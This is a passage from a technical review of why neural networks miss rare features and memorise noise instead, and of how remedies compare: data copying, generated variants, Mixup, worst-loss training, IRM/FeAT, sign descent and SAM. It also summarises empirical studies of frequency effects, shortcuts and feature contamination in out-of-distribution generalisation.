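$$\frac{10c}{N} \ \text{ for the minor feature,} \qquad \frac{16c}{N} \ \text{ for the noise of one photograph from above.}$$

Their ratio is 10 to 16 for every $c$. The next table gives the resulting times for the cubic network.

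| Copies of each photograph, $c$ | Time to learn the major feature | Time to learn the minor feature | Time to memorise one photograph from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 3,030 |
| 100 | 218 | 2,180 | 330 |
| 999 | 396 | 396 | 60 |

Memorising is 6.6 times as fast as learning in every row. With 999 copies, the two views are equally common, but the network still memorises the ten photographs before it learns even the side view. When its output on those photographs reaches 5, its alignment with the minor feature is 0.0122, the same as without copies. The threshold stays at about 64 distinct photographs for the cubic network and 16 for the near-linear one.

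The same holds for the quadratic activation in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, where each training step increases the alignment with a rare feature by a fraction proportional to $\rho$, and the alignment with one example's noise by a fraction proportional to $\sigma^2/n$. Copying the rare examples multiplies both fractions by the same number. Reweighting does the same by multiplying the loss on each rare example by $c$ instead of copying it.

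Repetition can still help if there are enough distinct examples but too little training. With 100 photographs from above among the 10,000, the cubic network needs about 19,800 units of time to learn the minor feature, so a run that stops at 5,000 would not learn it. Including each of those 100 photographs ten times would cut the learning time to about 2,200.

### Generated variants

A variant of a photograph that keeps the feature but has new noise counts as another distinct example. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* compares such variants with copies in a two-patch model with a cubic activation. Some inputs contain a feature that the network learns quickly, and the rest contain a fainter one that it learns slowly. The developer expands the slow group to $k$ times its size, and the theorem then describes one gradient step early in training. Copies and variants strengthen the slow feature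 equally, but copies also make the network learn each repeated noise vector $k$ times as much.

Even if the generator adds noise of its own, the variants still reduce how much noise the model learns on average, according to the theorem, if a measure of their noise is less than $k+1$ times that of the real images. At the start of training, this measure grows with the fourth power of the noise length, so for $k = 5$ the generated noise could be up to about 1.57 times as long as the real noise.

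In the running example, adding six variants of each photograph would raise the minor-feature count from 10 to 70. The cubic network would then learn the feature by time 28,500, slightly before it memorised any one image at 30,200. This assumes that the variants share no noise with their originals. If half of the squared noise length carried over from each photograph to its variants, the feature would supply 52% of a near-linear network's output on these images, compared with 81% if the noise were entirely new and 38% if the variants were exact copies.

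The paper's method, TADA, first trains a network for a few passes, then divides the training images into two clusters according to the network's outputs. It treats the cluster with the higher average loss as the slow group. To make a variant, it adds noise to a real image and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise. In the running example, the ten photographs would be easy to find at time 1,000, when the network has fitted the side views and little else. Once the network has memorised the photographs, their loss is low and this method can no longer find them.

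On CIFAR-10, copying worked best at $k = 2$ and generated variants worked best at $k = 5$. TADA expanded only 30–40% of the training data and improved results by up to 2.8% in the main comparisons. The gain was larger for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, whose error on CIFAR-10 was 37.3% with the original data, 34.2% with copies and 27.4% with variants. The growth equations do not explain why copying helped at all, but some slow features in CIFAR-10 may already have had enough distinct examples and needed only more training.

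Generating variants of only the slow images also gave a lower error than generating variants of every image. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, the error was 8.55% without the generator, 8.92% with variants of the whole training set, and 8.08% with variants of only the slow images.

The generator needs to start from real photographs that show the minor feature. A CIFAR-10 network trained with images generated from random noise and a class name did worse than one trained without generated images. A generator asked for "a photo of a car" would probably produce mostly side views, which contain no new examples of the minor feature. When the generator started from a real image, too few denoising steps left the variant too close to the original, and too many introduced too much new noise. Of the settings tried, 50 steps worked best.

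These experiments measured average accuracy, and "slow" is a broader category than "rare". They support the prediction about repeated noise, but they do not show how many distinct photographs of a rare view a generator needs.

### Mixing rare and common examples

Mixup, unlike CutMix, averages whole inputs. From two training examples it makes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j ,$$

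where $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1. If one example has a common feature $v$ and the other a rare feature $v'$ in the same position, the mixed patch is $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v'$. A neuron that has begun to respond to $v$ also responds to this patch, and the resulting update moves its weights towards $v'$ as well. The common feature therefore helps the network to learn the rare one, even though the two are at right angles.

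*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* calculates the size of this effect. With constants left out, the alignment with the rare feature grows early in training at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w\cdot v') \approx \rho\,(w\cdot v') + \frac{\rho}{P}\,(w\cdot v),$$

where $P$ is the number of patches. Plain training has only the first term. The second does not depend on how well the network already knows the rare feature, so it can lift that alignment from almost nothing. When the alignment with $v$ has grown to some value $A$, the alignment with $v'$ is at least of order $\rho A$.

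That is enough in the paper's data model, where plain training fails on the rare feature but Mixup reaches a test error close to zero at some iteration. The theorem relies on the misleading traces being very faint, with a strength of order $1/n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, with all constants set to 1, $\rho$ is 0.001 and the trace strength is 0.0001, so the network responds about ten times as strongly to the rare feature as to the trace. A trace of strength 0.2, as in the earlier example of a reflection that looks like a waterline, would be far stronger than the rare feature.

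The theorem also assumes extremely small starting weights, with a standard deviation well below $n^{-3}$, or $10^{-12}$ for 10,000 examples. From there, reaching a rare-feature alignment of order 0.001 is an enormous increase. In the running example, the alignment starts at 0.01. The early boost would add at most about 0.001 by the time the network has learned the major feature, too little to change the outcome. Mixup might still help later in training, but the proof does not establish that it would.

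The paper's simulation is less extreme. It used 300 examples, 10% of which had a rare feature, and noise with a squared length of 45. Each label had its own rare feature, which appeared in about 15 examples. Plain training learned the rare features much less well than Mixup did. Switching Mixup off halfway through 20,000 iterations did not weaken what the model had learned of the rare features, and it strengthened its learning of the common ones.

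The proof suggests that stopping Mixup early works because Mixup provides its main benefit while the network's outputs are still small, and later training without it does not undo what the network has learned. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, stopping Mixup after 125 of 200 iterations gave substantially higher accuracy than using it throughout. With random crops, flips and weight decay, stopping after 150 beat full Mixup for all four networks tested, most clearly for the two simpler ones.

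A further experiment casts doubt on the usual explanation for Mixup, which is that it makes a network behave linearly between training examples. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 did about as well when the images and labels were mixed in different proportions, such as 0.7 for the image and 0.8 for the label, or even when the two proportions were chosen independently at random. This fits an explanation based on mixed features better than one based on matching labels. But the CIFAR-10 experiments did not measure accuracy on rare features separately.

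### Training on the worst-fitted examples

The average loss can be low even when the loss on every rare example is high. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, therefore propose minimising the largest loss on any training example. At each step, their algorithm picks an example, half the time uniformly at random and half the time using weights that rise for examples the network does badly on. An ordinary optimiser then updates the network on that example.

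Their theorem gives separate sample requirements for typical and rare cases. Suppose rare cases make up a share $\rho$ of the data, and the aim is an error of at most $\epsilon$ on each kind. If a rule fits every training example, it meets this aim with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$n \ge C\left[\frac{V\log\frac1\epsilon+\log\frac1\delta}{\epsilon} \;+\; \frac{V_1\log\frac1g+\log\frac1\delta}{g\,\rho}\right].$$

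$C$ is a constant and $V$ is the VC-dimension of all the rules under consideration. $V_1$ is the VC-dimension of the rules that have an error of at most $\epsilon$ on typical cases. Each of these rules has an error on rare cases either below $\epsilon$ or above $g$.

Multiplying the second term by $\rho$ gives the required number of rare examples, which can be small if typical examples have already eliminated most rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler illustrate this with face detection. Ordinary pictures teach a model to recognise eyes, noses, mouths and skin colour. A few unusual pictures, such as a watermelon with marks like eyes, then show which combination of these features makes a face. In their illustration, $g$ is 1/8, so the factor $1/g$ is 8. Without the gap, an error target of 1% would give a factor of 100.

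The condition fails in the running example. Side views do not constrain how the network responds to the minor feature or to noise, in any combination. The remaining rules can have almost any error on photographs from above, so there is no useful gap, and they are flexible enough to memorise ten photographs. The theorem covers every rule that fits the training set, including the one that memorises, so it cannot guarantee a good result from so few rare examples.

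Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler trained a network to tell faces from other image crops. Their algorithm fitted the training set perfectly after 30 passes, while ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000. On new crops, the error was 0.14% with their algorithm and 0.35% with ordinary training. At a training error of 0.13%, only one example in 769 is misclassified, so ordinary training spends most of its time on examples that the network already gets right. The result shows the value of finding the exceptions quickly, but it does not address a network that has fitted all its rare examples through noise, as in the running example. There, focusing on the ten photographs is another form of reweighting and leaves the ratio of 10 to 16 unchanged.

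This approach is dangerous when some labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples also have a high loss. If 1% of the labels in the running example are wrong, about 100 photographs are mislabelled, nearly all of them side views, while only ten photographs were taken from above. If every poorly fitted example were given 99 times its normal weight, the mislabelled side views would cancel out the roughly 9,890 correct ones at the start of training, and the network would not learn even the major feature.

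Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler removed wrong labels from their experiment's data by first training a network in the ordinary way and dropping every crop that it misclassified, which could also drop correctly labelled rare examples. For data with outliers, they analyse training on a small random subset, which may contain rare examples but no outliers. Their numerical example needs about 4,600 rare examples for each outlier to keep the chance of failure below 3%, so with ten rare examples it gives no guarantee against even one wrong label.

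### Finer labels

More detailed labels can help even without more images. The 2024 theorem on fine-grained labels shows that a network trained on them learns subclass features that it misses when trained on class labels.

The slanted drone photographs are a similar case. When they are labeled "car", the network can fit them by detecting wheels, without learning much about the roof. If the label is "car from above", detecting wheels isn't enough, because cars photographed from the side also have wheels. The ten photographs then keep changing the weights until the network fits them in another way.

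Even with finer labels, a network may fit noise instead of the subclass features. With only ten such photographs, the cubic network would still memorise them before learning roofs. Finer labels therefore help most when every subclass has many images and the class feature is what keeps the network from learning the subclass features.

### Training objectives for OOD robustness

Some training objectives are meant to make a network rely on features whose link to the label is the same everywhere. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* analyses a widely used one, IRMv1. IRMv1 divides the training data into environments, such as photographs from different places, and adds a penalty if rescaling the network's output would lower the loss in any of them. If a feature's link to the label varies between environments, no single scale minimizes the loss in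 all of them, so the penalty discourages the network from using that feature.

The penalty is zero if the network's output is zero, so under a strong enough penalty, a network that starts with small weights can satisfy the objective by learning nothing. The paper proves that such a network learns neither the stable feature nor the spurious one. After enough plain training, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the stable feature and weakens the spurious one if the network already responds well to both. But if the network has barely learned the stable feature, the same step weakens that feature further. These last two results assume a linear activation and cover a single step.

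In this model, the network neglects the stable feature because it is more weakly linked to the label than the spurious feature is, not because it is rare. The stable feature appears in every input. Rare features pose a similar problem, though. An objective that chooses among learned features can do little if the network responds to wheels but not to roofs. And once a network has memorised the ten photographs, they add almost nothing to the loss.

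The paper's remedy, FeAT, is meant to make the network learn more features before it is trained with an objective such as IRMv1. After each round of training, FeAT separates the examples the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The next round concentrates on the misclassified group with the highest loss while preserving performance on the correctly classified examples. On ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour is a misleading cue, applying IRMv1 to fixed features gave an OOD accuracy of 59.8% after plain training and 70.6% after FeAT, close to the 72.0% of a reference network trained without the misleading cue. The gains were smaller on more realistic data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.0%.

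Too many rounds of FeAT can also reduce OOD accuracy. On ColoredMNIST, accuracy was 70.6% after two rounds, but a third reduced it to 10.1% by destroying useful features.

In the running example, FeAT would have to separate the misclassified examples from the rest before time 30,000, while the network still misclassifies some of the ten photographs. After that, training accuracy is 100%, so no misclassified examples remain to separate. Even if FeAT separated them in time, the next round would concentrate on the same ten examples of the feature and the same ten noise vectors.

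### Faster optimisers

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights that matter only for rare inputs change slowly. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. It is a simplified version of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

Yadav, Xie and Li (2026) prove in *Provable Benefit of SignGD* that this difference can matter greatly. Their model has one adjustable score for each of $d$ words and learns how often each word occurs, ignoring context. The $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. The gradient for a word's score is the word's predicted probability minus its true frequency. With 10,000 words and equal initial predictions, the gradient is about 1,300 times as large for the most common word as for the 5,000th, although the most common word's score has to change only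 about four times as much.

For a fixed step size and a small fixed error, the number of gradient descent steps must grow almost in proportion to the number of words, $d$. The number of sign descent steps grows only as $(\log d)^2$, up to smaller factors. For 10,000 words and an error of 0.1, the upper bounds guarantee success after 25,000 steps of gradient descent or about 1,600 of sign descent.

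These results assume that the optimiser has access to the exact word frequencies. When it has to estimate them from samples, the comparison can reverse, so sign descent's advantage in steps does not imply an advantage in data. For a total of $N$ sampled words, the best bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) falls roughly as $(d/N)^{1/2}$, while the best bound for sign descent with weight decay falls only as $(d/N)^{1/3}$. With 10,000 words and 100 million samples, the SGD bound is about 0.02, but the bound for sign descent is larger than the loss before training, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. These are only upper bounds, but in experiments on the same model, sign descent also had a higher loss than SGD with batches of 64 or 1,024 samples, though it had a lower loss with batches of 32,768.

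*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that the developer has not identified. It bounds the time before training leaves an initial phase in which it favours the majority whatever the hidden minority is. If the minority's influence on the loss is ten times weaker, the bound is ten times larger for sign descent and 100 times larger for gradient descent, ignoring a logarithm that appears in some gradient descent cases. When training leaves this phase, the network may still not have learned the minority's features.

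Lezane and colleagues also compared practical optimisers on a dataset of about 581,000 forest plots, where the task was to tell lodgepole pine from all other cover types. Aspen, one of the other types, made up 1.6% of the data. AdamW, a version of Adam, reached 63.9% accuracy on aspen and 91.0% on the majority, compared with 51.4% and 88.3% for SGD. They describe this as an advantage in early learning. Although aspen was a small share of the dataset, it still covered about 9,300 plots, so the result provides little evidence about learning from ten examples.

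The CIFAR-10 experiment also suggests that some optimisers learn the minority class faster than others. With cars as the minority class, average minority accuracy over the first 30 iterations was 91.8% for AdamW, 86.0% for SGD and 96.5% for Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices. After iteration 40, accuracy on both the minority and the majority had reached 99%.

### Does faster learning reduce the number of examples needed?

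A faster optimiser can somewhat reduce the number of photographs from above that are needed, by carrying training further. One such optimiser is gradient descent with every step rescaled to the same length. With very small steps, it follows the same path through the weights as ordinary gradient descent, but it does not slow down as the loss falls. The cubic network needs about 56 photographs from above if training stops when its output on them reaches 5, but about 37 are enough if the faster method continues to an output of 20.

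Ten examples are still too few, because the network's output would have to reach about 135 before it learned the minor feature. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, an example's gradient rounds to zero once the network's output on it passes about 104, and rescaling a zero gradient has no effect.

In the patch model, sign descent can favour noise even more than gradient descent does. Suppose the minor feature occupies a single coordinate of a patch, while the noise is spread over a million. When only the ten photographs remain to be fitted, each step of sign descent increases the alignment with the feature by one step size. The alignment with each photograph's noise grows by about 1,000 step sizes, because many small changes add up. Under gradient descent, the noise alignment initially grows only about 26 times as fast as the feature alignment. If the feature is spread evenly over all the coordinates,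 the initial ratio is about 26 for sign descent too. By this estimate, sign descent needs at least as many examples as gradient descent. This problem doesn't arise in the word-frequency model, which has no example-specific noise to memorise.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is more promising because it acts on the competition itself. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and then uses the gradient from that point. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* proves that, early in training and for small movements, this slows noise learning. An example's noise contributes

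$$\frac{3}{n}\,r\,a^2\|\xi\|^2\left(1-\frac{3s}{n}\,r\,a\,\|\xi\|^2\right)$$

to the growth of its alignment $a$, where $r$ is the pull of the example and $s$ is the size of the movement relative to the gradient. Gradient descent lacks the factor in parentheses.

The same calculation also gives a reduction for the minor feature in the running example, but it is 6.4 times smaller at the start. SAM therefore narrows the gap between learning and memorising, and could lower the number of examples needed. To close the gap for ten photographs, SAM would have to slow memorisation by about 86% at the start, well beyond the small movements that the theorem covers.

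## Do real models fail this way, and how can the cause be identified?

Real networks often do worse on inputs that were rare in training, as the patch model predicts. But a low score on unusual inputs isn't enough to identify the cause, because a shortcut, a narrow network or an irrelevant background can also lower the score. Researchers can't locate the vector $v_1$ in a photograph, so they can't count the examples that contain it. Instead, they either measure a substitute, such as how often a word occurs in captions, or insert an artificial task whose frequency they control.

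### Concept frequency and accuracy

CLIP and similar models learn from images paired with captions, and can then classify pictures given only the names of the classes. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that steady gains in such a model's performance on a concept require exponentially more examples of that concept in the pretraining data. Later work on pretraining exposure, such as *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026), cites this result. Frequency may not be the only cause of the relation, however, because common concepts may also be easier to see or have more accurate captions.

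*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines combinations of concepts. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two concepts $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

Each generated image showed an object from an ImageNet class next to at least one other concept, and CLIP had to name the class. Accuracy rose with pointwise mutual information (PMI), with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. A correlation that high must be between averages over groups of images, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

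PMI is also a poor substitute for the minor-feature count, because a rarer pair of words can have a higher PMI. For example, two words that each occur in 0.1% of captions, and together in 0.001%, have a positive PMI, while two that each occur in 10%, and together in 0.5%, have a negative PMI even though that pair is 500 times as common. The image generator may also draw unusual combinations badly, which would lower CLIP's accuracy for a reason unrelated to its training.

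### Rare tasks inserted into language models

Huang and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing tasks that ordinary text doesn't contain. They picked 100 words at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words are followed by an arbitrary third word that shows whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third word is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing, so a model that has only memorised the training pairs can't answer the test pairs.

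Researchers inserted examples of the tasks into the training text of OLMo, an open family of language models, and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The rate ranged from about 1,000 task examples per batch to one every ten batches, and runs with models of the same size differed only in this rate. The larger models learned tasks at rates too low for the smaller ones to learn from, and they also did well on the test pairs. On the addition task, only larger models at higher rates went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

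The spacing of the examples mattered as well as their total frequency. In another set of runs, every model saw one comparison example per batch on average, but the examples came in groups of 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, with longer gaps between larger groups. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones left the model with a higher loss on the task. The growth equations can't produce this effect, because they average over the whole training set at every moment.

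To find out why size helps, Huang and colleagues compared the directions in which different text changes the weights, using the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the comparison task. They used the gradient over all 10,000 pairs as the reference direction, the best one for learning the task at that moment. They then split each training batch's gradient into a part from the inserted examples and a part from ordinary text, and measured the cosine similarity of each part to the reference, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

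When a batch contained the task, its full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 in the one-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity varied widely between batches, whether or not they contained the task. Batches of ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in that model, compared with 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the one-billion-parameter model.

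Huang and colleagues call this interference, and describe the similarity in the small model as mostly random collisions with the task direction. The measurement shows a task signal obscured by larger random movements. It doesn't show ordinary text systematically undoing what the task examples taught, because the average similarity is positive. Model size alone explains some of the randomness, because random directions overlap more in a smaller space. A neuron has 192 inputs in the 20-million-parameter model and 2,048 in the billion-parameter model, which by itself would make random similarities about three times as large in the smaller model.

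Huang and colleagues suggest a higher task frequency as an alternative to a larger model, and The Decoder's news report on the paper, *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, presents it the same way. But the experiment changed how often examples appeared and hardly changed the number of distinct examples. Over a full run of about 50,000 batches, each of the 5,000 training pairs appeared about 10,000 times at the highest rate and about once at the lowest. Even if the pairs at the lowest rate were drawn at random with repeats, about 3,200 different ones would appear, so the number of distinct examples varied by a factor of 1.6 at most.

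In the patch model, this is like copying photographs taken from above when there are already thousands of them, so the result isn't evidence that showing such photographs more often would work for a developer who has ten.

### Driving in unfamiliar conditions

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving networks in a simulator built from recordings of real drives, where the network's steering determines its next input. Switching from countryside to city, or from day to night, lowered success by about 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and rain lowered it by about 7%.

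One network trained on dry summer days in the countryside, using image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model. A second network also trained on countryside nights, and a third trained on all of those plus city days. The table gives the share of successful drives. All conditions are in summer, with other cars on the road and dry weather unless the table states otherwise.

| Test condition | Country days | + country nights | + city days |
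|---|---|---|---|
| Country, day | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| City, day | 60.6% | 70.1% | (in training) |
| City, day, animals | 63.6% | – | 87.5% |
| City, day, rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| City, night | 84.8% | 89.2% | – |
| Country, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |

The added drives were at night in the countryside, and neither network trained on city drives, so the rise from 60.6% to 70.1% does not show that more examples of a rare condition fixed the failure. Success in the city by day with rain fell slightly, and so did success at night with animals, even though the second network had trained on nights. If each figure rests on 100 drives, as the evaluation protocol indicates, the rise of 9.5 points is only about 1.4 standard errors for independent samples. Every network drove the same routes, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that.

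The third column is closer to what the patch model predicts. With city streets by day in the training set, success rose from 63.6% to 87.5% in the city with animals and from 78.7% to 93.1% in the city with rain, while success in the original condition hardly changed. None of the three networks had trained on animals or rain, so the first two probably did worse because they hadn't trained on city streets by day. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of a rare feature, because those streets went from absent to common in one step.

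Mallak and Maalouf also compared the effect of which drives were used for training with the effect of how many, using networks without pretrained features. They report that average OOD success was 11.8 points higher with 14 training drives than with 5. But the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer, so the season differed as well as the number.

| Training drives | Average OOD success |
|---|---|
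| 5 in spring | 45.4% |
| 5 in winter, with snow | 50.9% |
| 1 in autumn | 51.5% |
| 5 in summer | 52.4% |
| 14 in summer | 57.2% |

Replacing spring drives with summer drives added 7.0 points, while going from 5 summer drives to 14 added only 4.8. One autumn drive also did better than five spring drives. So the conditions the drives covered mattered at least as much as the number of drives. The averages are not strictly comparable, because what counts as OOD differs slightly between training sets.

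### Features lost in pretraining

A network can also lose a useful feature even when its training data contain many examples of it. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, give a small example with two features. Positive examples lie at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and negative ones at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. No straight line separates them, so the best linear classifier misclassifies only the point with the least weight in the mixture.

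If the lightest point is $(0,-1)$, the second feature alone is enough, and a network biased towards using few features drops the first. If a developer later wants to separate $(1,0)$ from both negative points, retraining the last layer can't do it, however many examples there are, because the positive point lies between the two negative ones in the remaining feature.

This mechanism requires a network that can't fit all its training data. Yang, Zhang and Bottou remark that training to zero error would make a network learn every feature. But in the feature-noise model, the network reaches zero training error by memorising noise, without learning every feature.

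In one experiment, researchers compared a single ResNet-50, a standard image network, with several briefly trained ones that differed only in their random seeds. The single network got about as much training as the others combined. The researchers joined the features of the separate networks and trained a linear classifier on them for each dataset.

| Networks × training steps | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
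|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 × 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 × 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 × 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Accuracy barely changed on ImageNet, the pretraining data, but rose by 12.5 points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Network size alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In earlier work by Zhang and Bottou, four joined networks reached 46.6% on iNaturalist, while one wide network with the same total number of parameters reached 37.3%.

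In-distribution accuracy therefore hid large differences in what the networks had learned, as it does in the running example. But the lost features were probably redundant rather than rare. In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view model, the starting weights determine which of two common features a network learns, so an ensemble of networks with different seeds can use both. Almost all of the networks would miss a feature that had too few examples, and combining them would not recover it. An ensemble is therefore an easy first check. If it fixes the OOD error, rarity is unlikely to be the main cause.

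### Reliance on a shortcut

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derives exact conditions for a shortcut to cause the failure. Each input has two cues, both equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The stable cue has a correlation $\gamma$ with the label everywhere, so it is right with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$. The shortcut has a correlation $c_{\text{train}}$ in training and $c_{\text{test}}$ in the test data. Given the label, the two cues err independently. A linear classifier, trained on the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, behaves as follows:

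- If $c_{\text{train}} > \gamma$, its predictions follow the shortcut alone.
- It is then less accurate than the stable cue on the test data if $c_{\text{test}} < \gamma$, by $(\gamma - c_{\text{test}})/2$.
- It does worse than chance if $c_{\text{test}} < 0$.

Showing that a network responds to a shortcut is not enough to explain an OOD failure. In Li's simulation, $\gamma$ is 0.55 and $c_{\text{train}}$ is 0.80, so in training the stable cue is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. The shortcut is right only 35% of the time on test data with $c_{\text{test}} = -0.30$, but 85% of the time with $c_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, where using it does no harm. If the stable cue is perfect, the classifier still gives the shortcut some weight but makes no errors.

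More data of the same kind doesn't help. Li proves that a learner that picks whichever single cue has the lower training error on $n$ examples will pick the shortcut with probability at least $1 - e^{-n(c_{\text{train}}-\gamma)^2/8}$. With the same numbers, this bound is 54% for 100 examples and 99% for 600. In the running example, by contrast, ten times as much data would raise the minor-feature count from 10 to 100 and end the failure.

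Accuracy well below chance points to a misleading cue, but the problem may be temporary. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Early in training, the open language models in the Pythia family favour the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. Nine further training runs also fell below 50%, to 27.7% on average. Accuracy later recovered to nearly 100%.

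Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, and did not reveal the problem. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to components that copy names from earlier in the sentence. When they replaced these components' output with an average, the correct name's score rose relative to the repeated name's. The component that suppresses the repeated name develops later. This kind of error ends with further training, so testing several checkpoints can reveal it. Noise memorisation, by contrast, would leave accuracy near chance even as training continued.

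### Feature contamination

A network can fail because of features that are unrelated to the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for inputs made up of core features, which always indicate the label, and background features, which are independent of it. All the features are orthogonal. Training draws a large fresh batch at every step, so no feature is short of examples.

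The cause is that ReLU neurons specialise. After some training, a given neuron responds to nearly all inputs from one class and almost none from the other. When it responds, the update adds everything in the input to its weights, background included, with a sign that depends on the class. For background feature $j$ with strength $z_j$, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf 1_{\text{own class}} - \mathbf 1_{\text{other class}})\,\mathbf 1_{\text{neuron responds}}\; z_j\big].$$

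Suppose the neuron responds to 95% of cars and 5% of boats, and a patch of bright sky has an average strength of 0.5 in both. With equal numbers of cars and boats, their contributions average $\tfrac12(0.95-0.05)\times 0.5 = 0.225$, so the neuron learns the sky along with the wheels. A linear neuron learns equally from both classes, so the two contributions cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks don't have this problem.

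The background features a neuron has learned do no harm as long as they stay the same. In the theorem's OOD test data, their strength turns negative, which lowers the neuron's response and can switch the neuron off, so that it no longer responds to the core features it learned. The in-distribution loss goes to nearly zero while the OOD loss stays large.

The evidence from real images is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and other robust pretrained models. The copies matched the originals on in-distribution data, but on OOD versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Spurious correlations can't easily explain the remaining gap, because a copy should rely on the same ones as the original.

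Rare features could explain it, though. The new networks were trained only on the in-distribution images, and may have matched the representation of the unusual ones through noise. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from contamination. In a further test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with a red border of random intensity learned visibly tinted features. This supports contamination, but the test didn't measure its effect on accuracy.

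Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were correlated. When many labels were wrong, among the networks that fitted the training set perfectly, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong ones. In a linear simulation with wrong labels, more data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. Fitting the wrong labels puts weight on features irrelevant to the task, and a shift in those features then causes errors.

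### A test that separates the causes

A developer can test for a missed minor feature by keeping the size of the training set fixed and changing only the number of distinct examples that carry the feature. In the running example, the developer could train networks on 10,000 photographs of which 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 show the view from above, with each extra one replacing a side view. Even at 160, the number of side views falls by only 1.5%. Both test sets stay the same throughout.

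For the cubic network, the growth equations predict a jump in OOD accuracy between counts of 40 and 80. OOD accuracy rises from 55% to nearly 100%, while in-distribution accuracy can rise only from 99.95% to 100%. A network closer to linear would improve at a lower count. Features that differ in strength or noise would spread the jump over a wider range of counts, so a gradual rise is compatible with the same cause.

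A rise alone isn't conclusive either, because the remedies for other causes also involve adding unusual examples. But the number needed depends on the cause. Suppose that in Li's simulation the shortcut has a correlation of $-0.30$ on the added examples. If these make up a share $s$ of the training set, the training correlation is $0.80 - 1.10s$, which drops below 0.55 only when $s$ exceeds 23%. That is 2,300 examples out of 10,000, or 23,000 out of 100,000. For contamination, if the added examples have the background reversed, the background's average strength reaches zero when they make up about 50% of the training set. The minor feature needs about 64 examples whatever the size of the training set.

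Two more comparisons help identify the cause. One adds copies of the ten photographs instead of new ones, and the other enlarges the whole training set without changing its mix of examples. The table gives the expected change in OOD accuracy for a network with the cubic activation and, in the other rows, for the model that describes each cause.

| Cause | 54 new photographs from above | 54 extra copies of the ten | Ten times the data, same mix |
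|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of the minor feature | Large gain | None | Large gain |
| Network too narrow | Possible gain | Same gain | None |
| Shortcut | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Feature contamination | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Memorised wrong labels | Almost none | Almost none | Possible loss |

Copying examples of a rare feature helps a narrow network because it raises the feature's share of the data, which makes common tasks less likely to displace it. Copying can also help an undertrained network that has enough distinct examples, so the comparison should use fully trained networks. To tell a shortcut from contamination, the developer can make the background vary independently of the label. This removes the shortcut, but contamination can still occur.

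### How close existing experiments come

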